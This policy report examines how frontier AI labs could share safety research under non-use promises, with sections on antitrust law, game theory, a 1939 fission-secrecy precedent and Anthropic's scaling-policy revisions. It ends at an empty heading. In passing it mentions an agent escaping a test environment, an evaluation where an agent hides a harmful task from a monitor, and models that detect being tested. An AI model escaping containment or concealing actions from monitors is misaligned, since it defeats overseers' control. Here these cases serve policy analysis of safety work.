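Companies wouldn't need a non-use promise if they shared only information that gives rivals little advantage. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of AI scientists in April 2025, calls such subjects areas of mutual interest. It compares them to aviation safety, where competitors Boeing and Airbus share information and standards. Its examples for AI include some ways of verifying claims about a system, standards for managing risk and some evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

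In 2025, Ben Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of technical safety research could be suitable for cooperation between geopolitical rivals such as the United States and China. They considered whether working together in an area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other. They concluded that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable. A verification mechanism might let one side confirm how much computing power the other used in a training run without seeing the model.

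Companies in the same country can cooperate more easily than rival states because they can sign contracts that a court will enforce. But their employees also change jobs and take what they know with them, so a company may lose a secret to a rival it has never cooperated with.

Sharing information under a non-disclosure promise works best for threat reports. If Google tells OpenAI that a criminal group is using a new trick to take over accounts, OpenAI can block the trick but can't use it to train a better model. The main danger is that the criminals will find out what the companies know, and the promise guards against that.

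Incident reports are nearly as suitable for sharing if companies choose the details carefully. After an agent escapes from a test environment, other companies need to know which gap it used and why nobody noticed sooner. They don't need to know how the developer trained it to work unaided for four days, which is the detail a competitor would most want. The bigger obstacles are probably embarrassment and the fear that the report will be used in a lawsuit.

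Evaluation methods differ in how much they could help advance capabilities. A scenario that tests whether a model will blackmail someone is of little use for making the model more capable. But SHADE-Arena, which Anthropic has released for other developers to use, gives an agent an ordinary task and a harmful one that it must hide from a monitor. Success depends partly on general skill with tools, so an engineer could remove the harmful tasks and use the ordinary ones to train a more capable agent. Any set of realistic tasks with automatic scoring has this problem to some extent. Companies could reduce it by sharing the results and a description of the method, but giving the tasks only to safety teams.

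A rule based on competitive advantage starts to fail with interpretability findings. It would immediately block Ana's discovery but would probably have allowed the paper on induction heads that the H3 team later used. It blocks some of the most useful findings and allows others whose value nobody has recognised yet. The rule could still work for narrow results, such as a probe that detects when one particular model suspects it is being tested.

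Most training techniques fail the test. Ruth's signal, for example, would help any frontier lab, even one with no interest in safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have failed too, at least once people saw how much it improved chatbots. Some techniques are exceptions, because companies sometimes want everyone to adopt a method. OpenAI published its technique for giving safe partial answers to risky questions, which it credits with part of GPT-5's improvement in resisting misuse. The company loses little if other chatbots become equally careful.

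This approach has a large practical advantage over the network proposal, because a company needs very little trust to share something its rivals can't exploit. This explains fairly well what companies have shared so far. But the approach leaves out most of the research that led Soares to propose a network. The two could be combined. Every company that wants threat and incident reports could receive them, while a much smaller group exchanges interpretability findings under a non-use promise.

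### Companies that publish less

Frontier labs have become more secretive since Soares wrote. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun waiting six months before releasing generative AI papers it considered strategic. Current and former researchers said the company was reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad beside others. Bowman and colleagues wrote that companies do much of the research on testing alignment internally and publish it late or not at all, which leaves blind spots because teams can't learn from one another.

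Such secrecy may have some of the effect Soares wanted, because a technique that stays inside one company for six months does less to speed up the others. But companies decide what to withhold based on commercial value, which gives them a reason to hold back a harmless paper that makes their products look bad and to publish a hazardous one that attracts customers or recruits.

Commercial secrecy also lets a company's own engineers use what it withholds, while safety researchers elsewhere never hear about it. To move towards the norm, a company would have to share this work with those researchers and restrict its own engineers' use of it, and it would lose more from the restriction.

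The habit of withholding research could nevertheless make private sharing easier. The participant in the discussion of the Frontier Model Forum suggested that a company's lawyers and press officers might be more willing to let researchers show sensitive safety work to other labs than to publish it, because the risk of bad publicity would be lower. That seems plausible for a study showing that a model deceives its users. It is less likely for a finding with commercial value, since a company would especially want to keep it from other labs.

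## What competition law allows rivals to agree

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids rival companies from agreeing to compete less at their customers' expense. A non-use promise can raise this problem because it may slow improvements to the companies' products. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to use a discovery like Ana's, their next models would cost more to train, and customers might pay more or wait longer for the same ability.

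Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that uncertainty about the law can deter even lawful cooperation. He cites Anthropic, which told the US government in 2024 that clearer rules would help determine whether and how AI labs can work together on safety standards.

### Two tests for an agreement

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so Anthropic wouldn't break it by deciding on its own to delay a model, even if OpenAI saw the delay and chose to wait too.

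Courts usually apply one of two tests to an agreement between rivals. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal per se, or automatically, so the companies can't defend them by pointing to good motives or good results. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all bring antitrust cases. So can customers and competitors, who may recover three times their losses. A company could therefore be sued even if the current administration approves of its plans.

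The table applies these tests to four agreements that AI companies might make.

| Agreement | Probable test | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Rule of reason | A report reveals release dates or product plans |
| Sharing safety methods | Rule of reason | Companies learn one another's plans and compete less |
| Promising not to use shared findings in capabilities research | Probably rule of reason, if the promise is narrow | Products improve more slowly |
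| Slowing development together | Possibly automatic illegality | Customers get better models later |

### Sharing reports and methods

Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports and testing one another's models are unlikely to raise serious concerns. The risk is that companies will share commercial details along with the technical ones. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how an agent escaped during tests of a model due in March, Anthropic also learns when a competing model will be released. OpenAI can avoid this by leaving out the date.

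The Justice Department and the FTC took a similar approach to computer security in 2014, when they said in a joint statement that companies could share technical information about attacks and defences with little antitrust risk if they designed the exchange properly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls the statement a useful model for AI, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, their models' capabilities or release dates.

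Exchanging safety methods is a slightly harder case because it can reveal more. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model may work out what the rival plans to sell. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 joint evaluation to public models because they feared attention from regulators. This is a guess, since ordinary commercial caution would explain the choice equally well.

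### Slowing down together

A coordinated slowdown carries the greatest legal risk, because a court could see it as a plain agreement to restrict output. Yet Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers it perhaps the most valuable safety measure available to the industry.

He applies the law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they meet predefined safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves.

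- If each company decides alone, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court could find it automatically illegal.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work, so a court might treat it as a joint restriction anyway.
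- If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

Written commitments, duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties would make a pause effective, but they would also help to prove that the companies agreed to it rather than deciding separately.

Safety is a weak defence in such a case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the premise that competition is good for the public. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient about AI, whose risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't customers. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider that finding out could take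 years of litigation.

### Where a non-use promise fits

Felstead's analysis suggests how each side would argue about non-use promises, though he does not discuss them. Suppose Ruth shares her training signal with three frontier labs, and each promises not to use it to cut training costs. A customer who sued them would say that each lab gave up a $10 million saving that competition would have pushed it to spend on better models or lower prices.

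The labs would reply that Ruth would have told them nothing without the promise, so they would never have had the saving they gave up. Their safety teams gained a way to find the training examples that make a model behave badly. Customers would get more reliable models and lose nothing.

American regulators have accepted this kind of reasoning. Under guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000, if competitors combined their efforts in a way that made them more efficient, the agencies applied the rule of reason to any restriction reasonably necessary for the benefits, even one that would be automatically illegal on its own. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. But courts have also used the rule of reason when competitors need a restriction to offer a product at all, or when judges have little experience with the arrangement, and both points would help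 the labs.

The labs' reply is much weaker for the company that made the discovery. In Soares's network, Ana's employer would also have to keep her discovery out of its capabilities research. It could have used the discovery without anyone's help, so customers would lose an improvement they would otherwise have had. A network could avoid this by binding only the people who receive a finding, but then every lab could still use its own safety research to build stronger models, which Soares wanted to prevent. Ana's employer could instead decide alone, before it shares anything, not to use the discovery. That is legally safer, provided the decision really is its own.

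A long ban causes a similar problem. A two-year ban would run well past September, when Dev's company would have found Ruth's signal anyway, so customers would lose improvements that didn't depend on her. The timed version of the exfohazard rule is therefore easier to defend than a fixed period.

The number of competitors that join also matters. The 2000 guidelines presumed a research collaboration lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead doubts that this presumption would help frontier labs. A network of one lab's interpretability team, two universities and a few nonprofits would leave plenty of competition, but if all the leading labs joined, customers would have few alternatives.

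Finally, the members' stated reasons could be used against them. If they say they made the promise because faster AI progress is dangerous, their argument will resemble the one that failed for the engineers. They would do better to explain that nobody would share research without the promise, and that the shared research makes their products more reliable. Both explanations may be true, but a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly quote Soares, whose main reason for a non-use norm was to avoid pushing the capabilities frontier.

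Courts would therefore probably judge a promise limited to other people's findings under the rule of reason, and it would have a fair chance of being upheld. If every leading lab promised never to use any safety research for capabilities, including its own, that would be much closer to an agreement to slow down.

### The waiver dispute of 2026

In a September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety discussions between rival labs or at least make them possible. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

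OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company's current safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. He and Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagreed less than it seems, because Lehane was talking about the existing discussions, while Amodei also wanted the labs to coordinate a slower pace, which is much harder to defend in court.

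The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulations can make it expensive to enter a market, and an exemption would let the companies already there compete less. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

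By October the request looked broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

A non-use network raises less concern about protecting incumbents than a slowdown does, because members could not use the shared findings to build stronger models than their smaller rivals. They might still be able to sell safer models, so excluding small companies without a good reason would invite the same complaint.

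Current and former officials think existing law leaves enough room for safety work. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, also suggested that existing law was sufficient, and promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room than the debate over waivers implies.

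Felstead largely agrees with them about what the law permits, but unlike them, he thinks companies may avoid lawful cooperation because a lawsuit would be so expensive. Some evidence counts against his view. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their sharing agreement without an exemption, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. But the Forum's agreement took about a year to work out, and outsiders can't count the projects that lawyers stopped.

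The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of unnamed antitrust experts on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies could lawfully offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefits.

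### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Four paying users of AI chatbots have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in Northern California. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) dates the suit to 18 September 2026. The plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers across the country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies made subscriptions worth less by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition.

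The complaint relies heavily on public statements. The plaintiffs allege that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to each company deciding on its own to slow down.

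The plaintiffs' main difficulty will probably be proving that there was an agreement. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without committing their companies to anything, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination as a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The case appears to be at an early stage, with no publicly reported ruling by early December 2026.

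A non-use network would be easier to sue in this respect, because its members would have put their agreement in writing. Plaintiffs could then concentrate on showing that the agreement harmed customers. They could also demand documents about the findings, including ones members had tried to keep secret. A judge can restrict who reads them, but lawyers and expert witnesses would still see them.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

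Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill for a limited antitrust exemption on 23 July 2026. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is meant to establish how antitrust law applies to "the sharing of artificial intelligence frontier model risks". Google endorsed it as a way to share threat intelligence and work together on standards and benchmarks, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

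The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026), and the House did the same with a companion bill. Neither appears to have advanced since. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026), but it is unclear whether the final version will include one.

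The exemption probably wouldn't cover a non-use promise. The Senate bill's stated purpose concerns sharing information about risks, whereas a non-use promise restricts what companies do with that information afterwards. A draft from the Law Reform Institute, which Felstead supports, is similarly limited to protecting companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a risk from a frontier model. Under such a rule, Dev could tell Ruth about a new attack, but the rule doesn't address a promise to leave her signal out of his company's next training run.

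Even sharing the research might not qualify. Ruth's method of tracing deceptive behaviour to its source could reasonably count as helping to reduce a risk. But Ana's discovery that some layers do almost nothing is not information about a risk, even though it is the kind of finding that needs a non-use promise.

In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta proposed broader wording in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would also exempt companies that exchange information solely to coordinate ways of reducing AI security risks through delay. Members of a network could argue that a non-use promise is one such way, because it delays the use of a dangerous finding. But the wording protects the exchange of information, so a court might still consider the promise separately. A network that wants protection for the promise should ask Congress to exempt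 it explicitly.

### Other ways to reduce the legal risk

Agency guidance would be quicker than a new law. On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors. Several commenters asked the agencies to protect AI safety work, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that collaboration between AI companies can increase competition. In 2024, Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption.

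The agencies could help by issuing guidance that they will apply the rule of reason to a promise not to use shared safety findings to advance capabilities, as long as nobody would have shared the findings without that promise. However, customers and state attorneys general could still sue, and a later administration could withdraw the guidance.

A network could also ask the Justice Department to review its plan in advance. In a business review, the department says that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. Felstead suggests that labs may not have asked because they feared the third answer, which would leave them just as uncertain and might draw attention to their plans. A favourable answer only describes the department's present intentions, so the department can still sue later. But the network would have to describe only its rules and members,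 not its secret findings, and Woodward's offer of a meeting makes a review seem more promising than it did in 2025.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects companies that do joint research, and they don't need anyone's permission to use it. Courts must apply the rule of reason to contracts for qualifying joint research, which can include experiments and the exchange of research information. Companies that notify the antitrust agencies can limit their potential damages to actual losses instead of three times that amount. The Act covers only contracts, so an informal understanding between researchers may not qualify.

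The Act excludes agreements that restrict the sale or supply of products, so it probably wouldn't cover a slowdown. It also excludes limits on members' other research, unless those limits are reasonably required to prevent misappropriation of a member's contribution or the venture's results. A ban on using Ruth's signal has a good chance of fitting that exception, because Dev's company would be misusing her contribution, but a ban on that company using its own discoveries would fit much less well.

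Standards bodies get similar protection while they develop standards. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or participants in the standards meetings under the White House Accord, could write a common procedure for keeping outside safety findings away from capabilities teams. Letting each company choose whether to adopt the procedure would make it look less like a joint restriction, but would also make it easier for a company to abandon.

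Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by banning companies from using safety research to advance capabilities, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It would first have to define which findings the ban covers, and even specialists find that difficult.

A network with European members would need separate advice. The European Union has a block exemption for research and development agreements that meet certain conditions. One premise of the regulation is that companies are most likely to promote progress when they contribute complementary skills or assets, which describes a good safety collaboration fairly well. Felstead mentions the exemption only as a subject for further study, and a network would be unwise to assume that it covers a promise to hold back improvements.

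## Giving members a reason to keep the promise

Companies may break a non-use promise even if a court would enforce it. A frontier lab that secretly uses another lab's finding gets a stronger or cheaper model, and the lab that shared the finding may never notice. Members will keep the promise only if they expect to gain more from future cooperation than from breaking it now. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a rough idea of how much more.

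### A game between two labs

Suppose Ana's and Ben's companies exchange interpretability findings every three months and promise not to use them in capabilities research. In each round, each company either keeps the promise or secretly breaks it. The table shows what they get, in arbitrary points, with Ana's company first.

| | Ben's company keeps the promise | Ben's company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
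| **Ana's company keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana's company breaks it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the two companies played only once, both would break the promise. If Ana's company keeps it, Ben's company gets 4 instead of 3 by breaking it, and if Ana's company breaks it, Ben's gets 2 instead of 1 by doing the same. Ana's company faces the same choice, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios also applies to labs deciding whether to slow down.

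Repeated exchanges give companies a reason to keep the promise. Let w be the weight a company puts on the next round, so that if w is 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 points now. Let p be the chance that the other company catches a breach in the round when it happens. If the other company catches one, it stops cooperating for good, and both companies get 2 points in every later round.

If Ben's company breaks the promise once, it gains 1 point immediately. If Ana's company catches it, it loses 1 point in every later round. Those losses are worth this much today:

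w + w² + w³ + … = w/(1 − w)

The expected loss is p times that amount. Keeping the promise therefore pays when

pw/(1 − w) ≥ 1, or equivalently w ≥ 1/(1 + p).

Planning to break the promise in every round until caught leads to the same threshold, because the company faces the same choice each time.

| Chance of catching a breach | Lowest weight on the next round at which keeping the promise pays |
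|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.99 |

The weight depends on patience and on the chance of a next round. If the exchange has a one in ten chance of ending each quarter anyway, perhaps because key researchers leave, the weight can't be above 0.9. With 10% detection, even a perfectly patient company would then break the promise. A company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead would also care little about later rounds.

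The calculation assumes that neither company knows which round will be the last. If they knew, both would break the promise in that round, which would remove the reason to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the start. The calculation also assumes that Ana's company can't deduce a breach from getting 1 point instead of 3. This is realistic if the damage appears only much later, in a competitor's sales.

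The least realistic assumption is that every finding is equally tempting. With a weight of 0.95 and 10% detection, the expected loss from a breach is 1.9 points. Ben's company would not use a finding worth 1 extra point, but it would use one worth 2. The promise would fail first for the most valuable findings, which are the main reason to have it.

The calculation also leaves out false accusations. Let q be the chance that cooperation ends by mistake in a round when both companies kept the promise. The condition then becomes w ≥ 1/(1 + p − 2q). If p is 10% and q is 5%, the company would have to care about the next round as much as this one, so any impatience would lead it to break the promise. Such mistakes are likely when companies can discover the same thing independently, as Dev's company might have discovered Ruth's signal. Suspending a suspected company for a year would lose less cooperation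 than expelling it, but would also deter it less.

Better checking would lower the threshold, and the loss of reputation that Conjecture relied on would add to the cost of getting caught.

### A race with a prize

A member may gain much more from breaking the promise if the leading company wins most of the market. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this kind of race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper covers how fast labs develop AI, not whether they keep promises about particular findings, but the same commercial pressure would act on members of a network.

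In the model, three labs pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capabilities research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

Each lab that survives has a business of some value, and one lab also wins a prize for commercial leadership, which makes up half of the total value at stake. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, but not overwhelmingly. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, compared with about 33% if all three are level.

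Slowing down reduces the danger because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level of capability. Gan calculates how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Danger here means cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A racing lab accepts the month if the reduction in H is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value.

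The formula comes from comparing what one lab loses and gains by delaying. A lab that delays by a month loses r because its reward comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. But slowing one lab removes only 1/N of the danger that slowing all of them would remove, so multiplying the losses by N gives the formula. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule slowed all the labs equally, none would become less likely to win, and they would accept a month of delay for only a 0.25% reduction in the danger.

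| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets their pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay them by up to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

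Removing the contest first closes 63 points (91%) of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan instead starts by making each lab count all the danger it causes, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities research. The model therefore can't show that real labs race because of a prize. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the gap shrinks to 21 points, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

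Each lab also chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't respond to a rival's breach as Ana's company could in the two-lab game. Gan notes that letting strategies change over time could alter the results. He also points out that even under a common rule, a lab that secretly speeds up improves its odds. He cites Fudenberg and Koh, who found that slowing down is harder to sustain when labs can hide their capabilities.

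In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed. But greater safety makes speed more attractive, so labs raise their spending on capabilities research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. If sharing safety research through a network made it this much more productive, members would keep about three-quarters of the benefit and lose the rest to faster development.

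Another result seems to contradict Soares. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Partial publication would slow them less, because labs regain an advantage from whatever they delay or keep private. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, which the model does not include. Companies that already withhold strategic research are far from full, immediate publication, so this result is a poor reason for one interpretability team to publish everything.

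### Physicists and the secret of fission

In 1935, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed something very similar to Soares's network. He feared a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles released by one atom make other atoms release more. He wanted physicists to share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what happened from the participants' papers and interviews. Leading British physicists thought a chain reaction was unworkable and that secrecy was alien to science.

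By January 1939 chemists and physicists had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. On 2 February Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that fission might release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction and make extremely dangerous bombs possible. He said he might cable later if physicists agreed to stop publishing. Joliot's team heard nothing more for weeks, assumed the idea had been dropped, and in March published its discovery that fission does release neutrons.

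Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia University. Fermi believed in open publication, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked *Physical Review* to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would receive copies privately. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, and several American laboratories promised to cooperate.

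Joliot's team refused in early April. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists. The team doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia instead of from Fermi or Niels Bohr. If others published first, the team might lose both credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The team also doubted that papers circulating in four countries could be kept out of Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken American news release had also given the impression that the main discovery was already public in the United States.

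In the US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth attributes the refusal more simply to an American letter in *Physical Review* that predated the full agreement. Weart's account rests on better evidence about the French side. It also matches the two-lab game, since the French team expected others to break the promise and did not want to be the only one keeping it.

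On 22 April *Nature* published the team's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design, and Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This low absorption made carbon suitable as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. German scientists later got the measurement wrong and replaced carbon with a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. If Fermi had published, they might have corrected the mistake.

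Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before publishing them. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, and Weart dates it to around the start of June. The committee circulated sensitive papers to a limited group and released harmless ones. Breit expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of their authors' public spirit. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful. It was voluntary throughout and still nominally in force in June 1945.

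Breit had several advantages over Szilard. German troops were overrunning France, so physicists who had opposed secrecy a few months earlier now accepted it. Breit also had an official committee behind him, and he could reach most authors through a few editors. Researchers lost less by withholding their papers because they would still get credit later. Szilard had gone further and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers.

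A modern network could copy some of this by registering findings with dates, publishing them later under their authors' names, and asking respected researchers at several labs to issue the invitation together.

But Breit's committee restricted what physicists published, not how they used their findings. American physicists kept their findings from Germany and then used them to build the atomic bomb. Anyone could notice a breach by reading a journal, so the chance of detection was close to 100%. Ben can use Ana's discovery in his company's next training run without publishing anything, so no editor would have a chance to stop him. The physicists also had a common enemy, whereas the members of an AI network would have to restrain themselves while competing with one another.

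### Promises that an AI company changed

Anthropic has had an informal understanding about restraint, and it has also made written commitments that it later changed. In its 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities work because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It had also delayed releasing its first Claude model and used it for safety research instead.

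Some people in the field thought Anthropic had committed to more than this. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented it as better than competitors' models on many tests, they argued that it had abandoned an understanding that it would not push the frontier. Others replied that it had never made such a promise. The 2023 statement supports the second group on written commitments, since it set no limit on how capable Anthropic's models could be, but it doesn't settle what the company's leaders told people in private. A network can avoid this kind of dispute by putting its promise in writing before anyone relies on it.

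Anthropic made written commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records changes to the company's commitments. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, explaining that frequent tests were crowding out better ones. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its third level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that this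 hardly affected the risk because so few employees could steal a model.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that the company "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the change as the end of the pledge to pause.

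Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for more capable models, such as security against the most capable states. Anthropic also thought the policy had done some good by pushing Anthropic to build better filters against biological weapons and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

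People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that the policy had always allowed revisions and had warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers didn't make similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any lab's safety commitments. The warning is a good defence against the charge of breaking the policy's terms, but a weaker one against the complaint that people had relied on the pledge to pause, because a commitment that ends when competition becomes intense gives little protection when people need it most.

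A network should still copy one feature of the changelog. Anthropic publishes each new version and records the differences, so outsiders can see what it has given up. Ruth would want at least this much from Dev's company, and preferably a rule that any change applies only to findings she shares afterwards. Without that rule, the company could accept her signal and then change its promise before using it.

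Broader evidence on voluntary commitments is also mixed. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 AI companies on what they had publicly disclosed about meeting their commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights but disclosed nothing would have scored zero, so the study probably understates compliance. Compliance with a secret non-use promise would be even harder to score.

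### Handing the lead to less careful labs

Anthropic's main argument for the 2026 change applies to any form of restraint. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Axios reported that American labs and policymakers have the same fear about China.

Gan's model supports part of this argument. If one lab alone cuts its capabilities research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formulas, the careful lab would finish about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under a common rule, which would bring it down to 6%.

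A non-use promise sets a lab back much less than this, because it rules out only one source of ideas. A careless competitor outside the network gains nothing from the promise as long as nobody leaks the shared findings. The objection is stronger when a lab must also ignore discoveries by its own safety researchers. Ana's employer could fall behind if a competitor made her discovery independently, and the disadvantage would grow with each such case.

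### Promises that wait for other people

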